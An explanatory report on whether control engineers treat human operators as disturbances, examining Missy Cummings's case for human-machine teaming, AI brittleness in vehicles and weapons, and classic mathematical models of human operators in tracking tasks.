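# The Human Operator as a Disturbance in Control Engineering, and Human-Machine Teaming as the Alternative

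## Control loops, disturbances and operators

Control engineers design machines and processes to behave in a chosen way, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees or an aircraft on its heading. Pilots, drivers and plant staff start most of these systems, monitor and correct them, and take over when something fails. Since at least the early 1950s, engineers and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have considered how much of that work should stay with people. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, the systems engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot Missy Cummings (2014) wrote that many engineers in the field see the operator as "a mere disturbance in the system that can and should be designed out". Advocates of the main alternative, human-machine teaming, argue that designers should make person and machine interdependent partners, each able to observe, predict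 and direct the other.

"Disturbance" is a technical term in Cummings's sentence, and the charge is hard to judge without knowing its meaning. The term is easiest to explain with a device that many drivers have used.

### Cruise control on a hill

A control system has three essential parts, according to the textbook chapter *Analysis of Linear Control Systems*. The plant is the thing under control, sensors measure it, and the controller compares the measurements with the desired values and adjusts the plant's inputs accordingly. In a car with cruise control, the plant is the car with its engine, the sensor measures speed, and the controller sets the throttle. The driver chooses the desired speed, which engineers call the reference or setpoint. Cruise control reached the market in 1958 as an option on the Chrysler Imperial, according to Caltech's *Cruise control*.

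The controller works on the error, the wanted speed minus the measured speed. A positive error means that the car is too slow and the throttle should open. The arrangement is a feedback loop, because the throttle changes the speed and the measured speed in turn changes the throttle. A common rule for turning error into throttle is

u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫ e dt

where u is the throttle setting, e is the error, and k_p and k_i are numbers that the designer picks. The first term responds to the error at this moment. The second, the integral term, responds to all the error that has built up so far.

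Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulate a car reaching a hill. The 1,600 kg car travels on the flat at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with the throttle at 0.17 of its range. After five seconds the road begins to climb, and a second later the slope reaches 4 degrees. Gravity slows the car, the error turns positive and the first term opens the throttle. That term alone could not bring the car back to the set speed, because it adds nothing at zero error and the car needs extra throttle for as long as the hill lasts. With the simulation's k_p of 0.5, and the simplified car model that Åström and Murray (2020) use for the same problem in *Feedback Systems*, the car would settle about 1 metre per second below the set speed.

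The integral term closes that gap. It keeps growing while the car is slow, so the throttle keeps opening and can settle only when the error is zero. With both terms, the speed in Murray and Åström's simulation never falls more than 1 metre per second below the set speed and is back to it after 20 seconds.

In early controllers, as Åström and Murray note, people set the missing correction by hand; engineers called it the reset value, and an early form of integral control was called "automatic reset". This is a small example of automation, which here means a machine performing a task that a person did or could do.

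Feedback also has limits. In the simulation, the throttle reaches its maximum on a slope of 6 degrees, and no controller can then get more power from the engine.

### Disturbance, noise and uncertainty

In cruise control, a hill is a disturbance. *Analysis of Linear Control Systems* defines a disturbance variable as one "which influences the plant but which cannot be manipulated", and gives wind on a tracking antenna as an example. This report adds the designer's intent to that definition. A disturbance is an input to the plant that the controller does not set and that the designer wants it to counteract. The standard method is feedback. The cruise controller responds to the change in speed, so it does not need to measure the slope. If a designer can measure the disturbance before it affects the plant, for example from a map of gradients, the controller can also correct in advance, which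 engineers call feedforward.

Noise is random error in a signal. Suppose the car runs at exactly 20 metres per second while the sensor reports 19.8, then 20.3, then 19.9. A controller that reacted to each reading would work the throttle back and forth for no purpose. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, warn that such rapid variation wears out actuators, the parts that move valves and throttles. The remedy is a filter, which smooths the signal before the controller uses it. Noise is usually fast and disturbances are usually slow, so a filter can remove much of the jitter and keep the slower change in speed caused by a hill.

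Model uncertainty is what the designer does not know about the plant. The engineer who tunes the cruise controller does not know whether the car will carry one person or five, or tow a trailer. A robust controller handles this by working acceptably across the whole range of plants the designer might face. Åström and Murray show a speed controller that, with the same settings, brings cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kg to a new set speed within about 5 seconds.

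These remedies can conflict. A controller that reacts strongly to error compensates better for hills, but it also passes more sensor jitter to the throttle and can make the loop oscillate. Feedback also doesn't suppress every disturbance. In one worked example in the 2006 draft (an abstract plant, not a car), the loop reduces disturbances with periods longer than about 20 seconds and amplifies faster ones, by a factor of 2.1 at worst. *Multivariable Control* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, LTH, accordingly gives the designer several aims at once: reduce load disturbances, avoid injecting too much measurement noise, stay insensitive to variations in the plant, and follow the setpoint.

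The distinction between noise, disturbance and model uncertainty also applies to people. A driver's unsteady foot resembles noise. A driver's sudden decision to overtake, which the controller did not command and cannot predict, looks more like a disturbance, at least from the controller's side. A designer who does not know how drivers will respond to a warning chime faces model uncertainty. A designer who calls the operator a disturbance chooses one of these descriptions and the remedy that goes with it.

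### Where a person can stand

An operator is the person who controls or supervises a system while it runs. Pilots, drivers and staff who run a system remotely are all operators. A person can occupy four different positions in relation to the control loop.

The operator's lightest duty is setting the goal. In an example from *Analysis of Linear Control Systems*, a home heating system runs without human intervention except that somebody must choose the temperature. Setting the goal can also be continuous work. In another example from the chapter, a person keeps binoculars trained on a moving object, and a motor turns an antenna to match the angle of the binoculars. The person updates the reference at every instant but never touches the antenna.

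A person can also be the controller. Lancaster University's *MATH319 Slides* describe a motorway driver who holds a speed with the accelerator, giving the engine less fuel when the car goes too fast and more when it slows. The driver reads the speed, compares it with the wanted speed and corrects the difference, and cruise control takes over this work. In early aviation, too, a machine took over from a person. The Wright brothers' aircraft was unstable, so the pilot had to correct it continuously, until Sperry's autopilot of 1912 used a gyroscope and a feedback mechanism to move the stick. Åström and Murray expected control systems to go on to take over higher-level decisions that operators had historically made, such as switching between operating modes.

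Once a machine does the moment-to-moment correcting, the person may stay on as its supervisor. This is supervisory control: a machine runs the process, while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, breaks the supervisor's work into planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. That is a long list for somebody whom a casual observer might describe as just watching. (Process engineers also use "supervisory control" for a computer that adjusts the setpoints of other controllers, with no person in the role at all. Human-factors researchers mean the human supervisor, and the debate about operators concerns that meaning.)

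Finally, a person can act on the plant from outside the control loop. Somebody who opens a window in the heated house changes the temperature without adjusting the thermostat. That person is a disturbance to the heating system, as a cold wind would be.

Operators can disturb a process even when their role in the control diagram is to set its goals. In *What is a supervisory system?*, Nimmo (2007), a process-control consultant, recalls that plant operators who adjusted setpoints by hand during the start-up of a polymer process would often overcompensate and "introduce new disturbances in the process".

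### One press of the accelerator

Suppose that a driver with cruise control on at 72 km/h presses the accelerator. What kind of input is that?

The first example is an imagined car in which the pedal adds to whatever throttle the controller has set. In the simplified model of Åström and Murray, adding a tenth of the throttle's range pushes the car forward as hard as a downhill slope of about three-quarters of a degree. The controller receives only the measured speed, so it cannot distinguish the pedal from a slope. The driver is therefore a disturbance in the full technical sense, and the controller corrects for the press as it would for a slope. The error turns negative, the integral term reduces the controller's throttle from 0.17 to 0.07, and the car returns to 72 km/h with the driver's foot still down. A press of more than 0.17 would keep the car above 72 km/h, because the controller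 would have no throttle left to remove.

Drivers would find such a car maddening, and designers know it. Cole's *Case Study*, a teaching exercise on cruise-control design, includes the requirement that the system "should allow the driver to travel faster than the set speed". It lists both pressing and releasing the accelerator as driver inputs, along with the on/off button and the brake. A designer could meet the requirement by suspending the speed loop while the pedal is down and resuming it on release, so that the system treats the press as a command rather than a disturbance.

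Whether a driver who presses the accelerator is a disturbance to cruise control depends on where the designer draws the boundary of the system. If the system is the car and its cruise controller, and its task is to hold 72 km/h, the driver is outside it and the pedal input is a disturbance. If the system includes the driver, and its task is to get everyone home, the driver is part of the controller and the disturbance is the lorry that pulled out ahead and made the driver speed up. It is a physical fact that the controller did not choose the driver's input, but whether it should cancel that input is a judgement about whose purposes the system serves and how far the designer trusts the driver's reasons. That judgement can be wrong in either direction, because the pedal signal is the same whether the driver is avoiding a lorry or has let a foot slip.

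### Three senses of designing the human out

The phrase "designed out" is looser than "disturbance", and it covers at least three things that an engineer might do.

One approach is to counteract the person's inputs. The person can still press the pedal, but the loop cancels the effect, as in the first of the two cars above.

Another approach is to restrict the operator's inputs. A speed limiter lets the driver accelerate freely up to a set speed and ignores the pedal beyond it. The driver is still the controller below that speed, but has a smaller range of possible actions.

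The third is to remove the person by giving the task to a machine and leaving the person no way to perform it, as in a car without pedals. However, the person is always removed from a particular position. The thermostat took over tending the heating, but the householder still chose the temperature. A car without pedals still needs somebody to name a destination, and it may have a supervisor in a remote control room.

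An argument for one of these does not automatically support the others. Evidence that machines hold a speed more steadily than people do supports taking the driver out of the speed loop, but it is no reason to ignore a driver who brakes. A limiter that prevents some crashes may justify the ceiling without justifying the removal of the driver. Much of the disagreement about operators is easier to follow once it is clear which of the three an engineer proposes and which position in the loop the person would leave.

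That leaves two questions about Cummings's charge. Do control engineers really think of operators as disturbances? And if they do, are they wrong to?

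## Cummings's argument about control engineers

Cummings flew for the US Navy for nine years, while computers were taking over part of the pilot's work. In her first aircraft, the A-4, she controlled the ailerons directly. In her next, the F-18, a computer received the stick's position and worked out how to set the control surfaces, which is called fly-by-wire. In a September interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she recalls that an average of one person died each month during her three years on the F-18, and she attributes all the deaths to problems between human and machine. Her figure is a recollection rather than an accident statistic, but the experience explains the direction of her career.

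In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, that she had looked for other work because of these deaths and because fellow pilots did not want her on the team. She earned a doctorate in systems engineering, taught at MIT and Duke University, and advised NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, from 2021 to 2023, according to George Mason University's *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023). She now directs that university's autonomy and robotics centre.

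### The 2014 essay

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* is a short opinion piece by Cummings for engineers and computer scientists who have to decide which tasks to leave to people. Her argument has, in effect, four premises and a conclusion.

1. The predominant engineering view is that designers should automate as much as possible. Many controls engineers see the operator as a disturbance. Others accept an operator grudgingly, because a regulator requires one or because something rare might go wrong.
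2. This view comes from training. Engineers learn to reduce variability and make systems predictable, and most learn little or nothing about how people work with complex systems.
3. Whether a machine can take over a task depends on how much uncertainty surrounds the task and on how reliable the sensors are.
4. When uncertainty is high, human induction and judgement are superior to anything a computer can do.

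Cummings concludes that engineers should build systems in which people and computers collaborate, instead of treating design as a choice between the two.

Premises 1 and 2 describe engineers, while premises 3 and 4 describe tasks and machines, so Cummings could be wrong about her colleagues and right about design, or the reverse. The conclusion also requires that a person and a machine do better together, which the premises do not establish. As evidence for this, she cites a chess tournament and an experiment with one operator and several robots.

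### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Premise 3 relies on a taxonomy of human behaviour that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, published in 1983. He distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Cummings added expertise (SRKE).

Skill-based behaviour is the sensing and moving that people do almost automatically after practice. Cummings's example is stable flight, which means keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed. Student pilots spend most of their training learning to scan the instruments, compare the aircraft's actual state with the intended one, and correct the difference. Rasmussen described such movements as responses to an error signal, and she points out that controls engineers learn the same idea in basic control theory. A pilot in stable flight corrects errors in heading and altitude much as a cruise controller corrects errors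 in speed.

Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure. When an engine light comes on, pilots know to consult a manual, because there are far too many procedures to memorise. They find the right procedure and follow its steps. Finding it can be hard, since a single alarm sound may indicate several different failures.

In knowledge-based behaviour, people draw on mental models that they have built up over time to form a plan. Cummings's example is the captain of US Airways flight 1549, who in 2009 lost all engine power and had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River. He ran through the options in his head and chose the river. (The flight computer then helped him to hold the glide, so Cummings also counts the landing as a success for collaboration.)

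Expertise, the level Cummings added, comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. She compares two pilots with thousands of flight hours each. Although their totals are the same, the pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than the one who has never had a failure. Experts can use judgement and intuition to assess an uncertain situation quickly, without comparing every possible plan.

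The levels have no sharp boundaries, and uncertainty tends to rise from skills to expertise. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) illustrated the same levels with examples from driving. The table combines those examples with the 2014 advice on automation.

| Level | Example from driving | How far to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping the car between the lane lines | Best candidate, if sensors report state and error reliably |
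| Rule | Stopping at a stop sign | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Recognising a stop sign behind leaves | In part: automation can organise, filter and synthesise data |
| Expertise | Making sense of several conflicting signs | People reason better, with automation as a teammate |

Cummings partly agrees with the engineers she criticises. She thinks automation arguably should replace people in skill-based tasks, because people tire, lose concentration and need about half a second to react. By 2014, aircraft had for years been landing themselves more smoothly than pilots could. Driverless mining trucks followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, and engineers had to program the trucks to vary their paths.

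She went further in the 2021 interview. She said that the US Air Force had let drone pilots take off and land by hand to make them feel needed, although the automation did both much better, and she considered the end of that practice progress. She would even let AI attack fixed targets such as buildings, because she thinks a pilot under fire is more likely to make a mistake.

Cummings is willing to remove the human from some positions in the control loop. She disagrees with the engineers about how far up the scale automation should go, and under how much uncertainty.

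### What engineers think, and why

Cummings cites no source for the sentence about operators as disturbances. She bases it on her own experience, including more than a decade of trying to teach engineers and computer scientists to consider the human early in a design. Her experience is some evidence, but students who need persuading are not a sample of practising engineers.

Some researchers describe the field as Cummings does. *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project description from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, says that the controls discipline has for years used "very impoverished human models", for example by treating the human as a disturbance. The team was proposing a richer model, so it had a reason to describe the failing in strong terms.

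Two other papers make similar remarks. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) calls it essential to model the social parts of a system as primary components rather than as external disturbances or noise, which suggests that some modelers do treat them as disturbances or noise. According to *Empowering cyberphysical systems of systems with intelligence* (2021), many real systems still treat the human as an external and unpredictable element, even though the main vision of researchers and engineers is a symbiosis of human and machine.

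These remarks are about how engineers model people. An engineer can treat a driver as a disturbance in a calculation without wanting a car that has no driver. The remarks are therefore better evidence for Cummings's claim that engineers see the human as a disturbance than for the claim that they think the human should be designed out. The remarks also don't show how common either attitude is.

There is also evidence against Premise 1. *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) traces manual control theory to feedback control engineers who, during and after the Second World War, needed to predict how well people would aim anti-aircraft guns. They described the operator mathematically as a kind of controller, so one branch of the discipline has put the person inside the loop since the 1940s. Premise 1 plausibly describes a habit, but nobody has shown that it is true of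 most control engineers.

Training is a reasonable explanation for the habit, and Cummings's best evidence is again her own classroom. In a 2018 workshop session, recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she complained about teaching levels of automation, a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Her students took the scale so literally that, on hearing of a level five, they would set out to design to it. She also worried that universities were marginalising human-factors research because it is not seen as real engineering. Rossiter, Serbezov and Visioli (2020), in *A survey of international views on a first course in systems and control*, examined opinions on what such a course should be. Studies of the curriculum cannot settle the matter alone, because finding a course without human factors would show a gap in training but not that the gap produces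 the attitude.

Cummings herself also offers a rival, financial explanation. She told the workshop that businesses see automation as a way to cut costs and overlook the people they will need to maintain the robots. In her 2021 paper, she blamed fierce competition in Silicon Valley for the release of immature products. A course in human factors would do little to change either motive. Engineers may also have good reasons to want less human input, and explaining how they came to prefer it does not show that they are mistaken.

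### Uncertainty and sensors

Premise 3 explains why one task can be much easier to automate than another at the same level. An autopilot has gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite navigation, so it can measure the aircraft's state more precisely than a pilot can. Surgical robots in 2014 had no comparably reliable sensors, and surgeons still guided them by hand. Steering a car is also a skill, but it depends on vision, and Cummings noted that driverless cars had extreme difficulty following a traffic officer's gestures.

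At the rule-based level, her example is a route-planning program. It usually finds the quickest path, but it may recommend a bad one if it lacks information about an accident or a storm. A person who knows about the storm can correct it.

Cummings plots uncertainty on a graph against the four levels but offers no way of measuring it, which is one weakness of her argument. An analyst can always decide, after machines have mastered a task, that it must have been low in uncertainty. She classes chess as low in uncertainty, along with the question-answering of Watson, an IBM computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The premise is more useful as she presents it at the end of the essay, as a set of questions to ask before building anything. Can the sensors supply data reliable enough to match a trained person's skill? Could a person make up for gaps in the machine's sensing or reasoning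 without being overloaded?

One of Cummings's later cases supports the premise but complicates the conclusion, because keeping people in charge does not help if they cannot act in time. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. She writes in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that the drone had no rules for protecting itself and that the US Air Force lost it. The drone also had human supervisors, but the delay on the remote link prevented them from intervening.

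### Human judgement and the AI of 2014

Premise 4 compares people with machines. For the machines' side, Cummings relied in 2014 on two examples that have aged in different ways.

The first was a result in computer vision. She wrote that an unsupervised algorithm, one that learns from images without labels, had recognised cats with only 15.8 percent accuracy. The figure comes from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), but it is not the accuracy for cats. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. One unit in the network responded to cat faces and separated them from other images with 74.8 percent accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8 percent.

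Le and colleagues then trained the network further, this time with labels, to sort pictures into about 22,000 categories. Its accuracy was 15.8 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier system and less than 0.005 percent for random guessing. The number Cummings quoted therefore measured performance on this labelled task, not cat detection or purely unsupervised learning. Her broader point still holds, because a cat detector only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no" was certainly immature. But vision systems that learned from labelled images were more advanced. In the same month as her essay, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) already compared the accuracy of the best of them with that of humans.

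Cummings's second example was Watson. She argued that people mistook its searches of vast databases for knowledge. Her 2021 paper cited reporting that judged Watson a costly and potentially deadly failure in medical uses such as cancer diagnosis, which supports her doubts. In 2014, however, she had also described Watson's planned role in helping doctors and nurses with diagnoses in a passage about the promise of human-computer collaboration, and the failure counts against that hope.

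Cummings supports the human side of the comparison with individual cases. The captain who landed on the Hudson judged well. The crew of Air France 447, which crashed the same year after ice disabled its airspeed sensors, could not cope, which Cummings attributes to a lack of knowledge and expertise. By her definition, pilots gain expertise by handling failures, so a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours has had little chance to gain it. Premise 4 is therefore true of some operators in some emergencies. Cummings gives no figures for how often people or machines handle such emergencies correctly.

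### Brittleness from 2018 to 2026

Cummings's most persistent objection to automation is that it is brittle. In 2014 she applied the word mainly to optimisation programs, which account only for the variables their designers thought to include. By the 2018 workshop she was also applying it to machine vision. She showed that a few pieces of tape could make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and that changing one pixel could alter what a system recognised. She advised automating fully at the lower end of the SRKE scale and keeping people in the loop wherever uncertainty was likely.

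The 2021 paper defines an algorithm as brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. For example, a vision program may find lane markings reliably until snow covers part of them, or recognise a road sign until a branch hides a corner of it.

Cummings argues that machine learning reasons only from the bottom up, assembling patterns from the raw data of an image. People also reason from the top down, using their expectations to fill in what they cannot see, so a driver can guess where a lane line runs under snow. Adding training images closes one gap at a time, and each new type of sensor requires another round of training.

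She also describes a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that collided with a lorry backing slowly towards it. The lorry driver expected the vehicle behind to make room, as a human driver would, but the shuttle had no rule for this. It was also unable to reverse, so even with perfect judgement it could not have backed out of the way. The case is therefore weaker evidence about machine reasoning than she suggests.

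In the same paper she argued that companies overstated how mature driverless cars were. On NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, she put them at level 6, a prototype that works in a relevant environment. Level 7 requires a realistic environment, which for a car includes snow, low sun and faded lane lines. Driverless cars have since been deployed more widely. In her 2026 interview she describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. Many of them must have been on the streets for that to happen, though the incident also fits her warning about unusual conditions.

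Cummings's claims about machine reasoning became bolder over time. In 2014 she said that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers "for now". In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council that a neural network, however deep, could never reason under uncertainty. The 2025 position paper says that machines have been very successful at skill-based and rule-based tasks in drones, but have not reached the higher levels of knowledge-based reasoning and expertise. Most of its evidence concerns GPT-4. In the studies it cites, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 percent of attempts and scored between 43 and 68 percent on complex eye diagnoses, far below trainee doctors.

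Those results are an outdated guide to what AI can do. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the strongest models of 2026 are far better at mathematics and at long, multi-step tasks. Expert reasoning about a clearly stated written problem is no longer a safe example of something computers cannot do. Low scores from one generation of models also cannot establish what neural networks will never do.

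Cummings's main demand in the paper, which depends less on ability, is that governments ban generative AI from weapons until developers can model and predict its hallucinations, meaning the answers it makes up. She has also argued on practical grounds, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that companies should not put generative AI into any safety-critical system, especially when no branch of government can evaluate it.

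In the September 2026 interview, she uses unpredictability to make the point. She says a language model will give different answers if asked the same question twice, because neural networks are nondeterministic by design. This is only partly right. A trained network normally performs a fixed calculation, so the same input produces the same output apart from small rounding differences. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because its software picks each next word partly at random, using probabilities the network calculates. Designers can turn off this random selection, and a network that detects pedestrians in camera images usually doesn't use it.

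The difference affects the remedy. Random variation resembles noise, which engineers know how to reduce. A brittle network can misread the same half-hidden sign in the same way every time, even though nobody knew beforehand that it would. That is closer to model uncertainty, and a hard form of it, because nobody can list everything that a camera on a public road might record. The designer of a robust speed controller, by contrast, can state the range of car weights it must handle.

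Cummings's recent evidence does not clearly show how much road vision has improved. Her team drove several recent car models in hands-free modes towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, repeating the test a couple of hundred times. She reports that one driver-assist system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. The interview does not name the system or give a detection rate. The result shows that carmakers still sell at least one brittle system, but little about the best ones.

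Cummings supports some uses of machine vision in cars. She calls automatic braking and blind-spot warnings must-haves because they work in the background while a person drives. She objects to features that steer and accelerate while the person watches. In 2023 she said that, in her own analysis of NHTSA's data, people in crashes were more likely to be seriously injured or killed if the car had such features. If drivers use these features mostly on fast roads, higher speeds would explain part of that difference, and she did not say whether she had allowed for speed.

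The remaining part of the brittleness argument in 2026 is about assurance. A system may perform very well on average while its designers are still unable to predict where it will fail or to make it recognise when it is in a situation it cannot handle. Others share Cummings's concern. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025) describes a workshop on overconfident AI in trucks and drones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that machine learning brings a level of uncertainty that calls for new approaches to safety. The University of York's *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) describes the risks of generative AI in safety-critical work as particularly acute.

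Another of her later arguments would hold however capable machines became. In her slides *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, Cummings (2024) wrote that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. She had explained to the Carnegie Council three years earlier that developers choose a model's parameters and decide how to label its training data, and that a choice that looks minor at the time can have deadly effects later. An engineer who removes the operator therefore still depends on fallible people, but their work now comes before the system runs. Whether that is an improvement depends on the errors. A software fault can affect every car that runs the software, whereas a driver's lapse affects one car on one day, but engineers can correct the software for the whole fleet once they find the fault.

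## How control theory represents a person

Cummings described how engineers think about operators. The engineers' equations are some evidence of this, because anyone who analyses a system with a person in it has to decide where the person belongs in the mathematics. Control theorists have mainly treated the person as the controller, as a source of noise within the controller, or as a disturbance from outside the loop.

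### The person as controller

Aircraft designers wanted a mathematical description of the pilot well before the Second World War, but the pilot's versatility discouraged them. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) quotes an early report to the Aeronautical Research Committee that described the task as almost impossible, because a pilot who followed one set of rules in one aircraft would change them in the next, perhaps without noticing. During the war Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, studied how people aimed a power-driven gun. He hoped that their movements would depend roughly linearly on the aiming error, so that engineers could use the theory they already had for automatic systems.

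In the standard experiment, called compensatory tracking, a person watches a display that shows only the error and moves a stick to keep that error at zero. The target moves unpredictably. The researchers then change the plant so that the same stick movement has a different effect.

McRuer and Krendel describe trials with one highly trained operator and, for the first row of this table, a less practised person. They also give the driving examples.

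| What the stick sets | Similar task in driving | What the person's stick movement follows |
|---|---|---|
| The output itself | Controlling speed | The error added up over time |
| The output's rate of change | Controlling heading at low to moderate speed | The error |
| The output's acceleration | Holding a position in the lane with little view ahead | How fast the error is changing |

To find what the three rows have in common, engineers look at how the person and the plant respond to oscillations. At a given frequency ω, in radians per second (one cycle is 2π radians), each of them enlarges or shrinks the oscillation, which is its gain, and delays it by part of a cycle, which is its phase lag. A complex number can hold both, with j as the square root of −1. Let Y_p be the person's response and Y_c the plant's. A signal that passes through both is multiplied by both, and McRuer's crossover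 model gives the product as

Y_p · Y_c ≈ (ω_c / jω) · e^(−jωτ)

The factor 1/jω represents integration, which makes the gain fall as the frequency rises and adds a quarter-cycle lag. The exponential represents a delay of τ seconds, which covers the time a person takes to perceive, decide and move. The combined gain is 1 at the crossover frequency, ω_c. The loop corrects errors that vary more slowly than this and does little about faster ones. The model applies only near ω_c, but behaviour in that region largely determines whether the loop is stable.

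The model implies that people adapt, because the form of the right-hand side stays the same whatever the plant is. If the plant integrates, as in the second row of the table, the person only has to respond in proportion to the error. If the plant doesn't integrate, the person has to integrate the error. If the plant integrates twice, the person has to undo one integration by responding to the error's rate of change. People also adjust how strongly they respond. When an experimenter makes the stick twice as sensitive, a practised operator moves it about half as far, and ω_c stays the same.

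The model also shows how much delay a person can afford. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction and feeds the oscillation it should remove. At the crossover frequency, the integration uses up a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians, and the delay uses up another ω_c · τ. What is left is the phase margin:

phase margin = π/2 − ω_c · τ

An operator with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second (one oscillation every 1.6 seconds) and a delay of 0.2 seconds has a phase margin of 1.57 − 0.80 = 0.77 radians, or about 44 degrees. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the margin falls to about 21 degrees. At about 0.39 seconds it reaches zero, and oscillations no longer die out.

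The slower operator could get the 44 degrees back by responding less strongly, with a crossover frequency (ω_c) of about 2.7 radians per second, but would then track the target less accurately. According to an approximation that McRuer and Krendel call the 1/3 law, the mean squared error, as a share of the target's mean squared movement, is about one-third of (ω_i / ω_c)², where ω_i is the highest frequency in the target's motion. For a target with frequencies up to 1 radian per second, the gentler response raises that share from about 2 percent to nearly 5 percent.

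Measured values are in the same range. For the plant in the second row, McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which leaves a phase margin of 41 degrees. For the third row, they report 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, which leaves about 29 degrees. People take longer to respond when they have to judge how fast the error is changing, so the loop is slower and less stable with the harder plant.

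The same two numbers, ω_c and the delay, can describe a person's condition. With practice, ω_c rises until it levels off. In a related test, the experimenter makes an unstable plant steadily more unstable until the person loses control, and the level of instability at that point gives a measure of the delay. Laboratories used this test to study alcohol, fatigue and enforced bed rest.

This tradition treats the operator as a capable part of the system, not as a nuisance. McRuer and Krendel call the pilot an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component, not an afterthought". They also warn that a pilot who works hard to adapt to a poor aircraft has less capacity left for the unexpected. Their data somewhat overstate how well a typical operator performs, because the subjects were well-trained, highly motivated men who gave one task their full attention.

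### The person as a source of noise

The crossover model never fits a real person exactly. Even in the easiest trials, the stick trace contains small wiggles that no fixed rule predicts from the error. Tustin used the term "remnant" for the part of the operator's control output that a linear model does not explain.

To measure it, experimenters build the target's motion from a few sine waves, ten of them in one widely used version. A perfectly linear operator who never varied would move the stick only at those ten frequencies, so any movement at other frequencies belongs to the remnant. The result is often given as a fraction:

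ρ² = 1 − (remnant power / total power of the stick movement)

If the remnant supplies a quarter of the power at some frequency, ρ² is 0.75 at that frequency. A value of 1 means the linear model accounts for everything the person did.

The remnant need not be random error, although some engineers call it "remnant noise". McRuer and Krendel list four possible sources: the person may respond to something other than the target, respond out of proportion to the error, change behaviour during the run, or add genuine noise. They found a smooth spread of frequencies in the data, without the spikes that regular sampling or strong non-linearity would produce. The remnant also grew with the size of the error. They concluded that most of it probably came from random changes in how the person processed the error, perhaps in the length of the delay.

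McRuer and Krendel could rule out the first source because their subjects had only one target to respond to, but a driver on a road has many. Suppose an analyst fits a tracking model to a driver's steering without a record of a pothole the driver swerved around. The analyst would count the swerve as part of the remnant, along with the tremor in the driver's hands, even though the swerve was a good decision and the tremor was a physical limitation.

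A later approach made the noise part of a fuller model of the person. Kleinman and Baron (1971), in *Manned Vehicle Systems Analysis by Means of Modern Control Theory*, a report for NASA, assumed that a trained and motivated operator does as well as human limitations allow. In this optimal control model, the operator keeps a weighted sum as small as possible on average. For one displayed quantity y and a control movement u, the sum is

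q · y² + r · u² + g · (du/dt)²

The weights q, r and g represent how much the operator cares about error, large control movements and sudden ones. Some come from the task, while others are the operator's own preferences, which the analyst has to estimate.

The modelled operator sees each displayed quantity and its rate of change after a delay, with random observation noise added. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, estimates the plant's state at the start of that delay. A predictor then projects the estimate forward to compensate for the delay, and a set of gains converts it into a command. Finally, the model adds motor noise to represent the difference between the movement a person intends and the one the hand makes.

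Kleinman and Baron first left out motor noise and treated all randomness as observation error. The modelled operator then performed unrealistically well. Because it had an exact record of its own control movements, for some plants it could calculate part of the state perfectly without using the display, which no person can do. Adding motor noise removed this advantage.

The noise also matters for predicting performance. Kleinman and Baron mention an earlier study of a hovering aircraft that left out the remnant and predicted the operators' gains to within a factor of two, but predicted their performance scores poorly. Kleinman and Baron's own model came close to the measured behaviour on simple plants, although the measurements were averages over only three or four people.

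This model treats noise as a limitation of an otherwise excellent controller. The modelled person has an internal model of the plant and uses the same estimation method an engineer would choose for an autopilot. Kleinman and Baron took the success of this assumption as evidence of how capable and adaptable people are, but the model's many adjustable parameters weaken that inference. In *Manual Control Cybernetics*, a review led from Delft University of Technology, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017) object that experiments cannot validate such over-parameterised models. If several combinations of noise, delay and preference reproduce the same stick movements, a good fit does not show which combination describes the operator.

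### What the models of skilled operators miss

Mulder and colleagues, who specialise in manual control, think their field has mostly studied compensatory tracking, an exceptional case in which people can only react. Drivers, by contrast, see the road ahead, and pilots usually have some idea of where they want to go next. The standard models also describe a fully trained person whose behaviour stays constant, so they explain little about how people learn.

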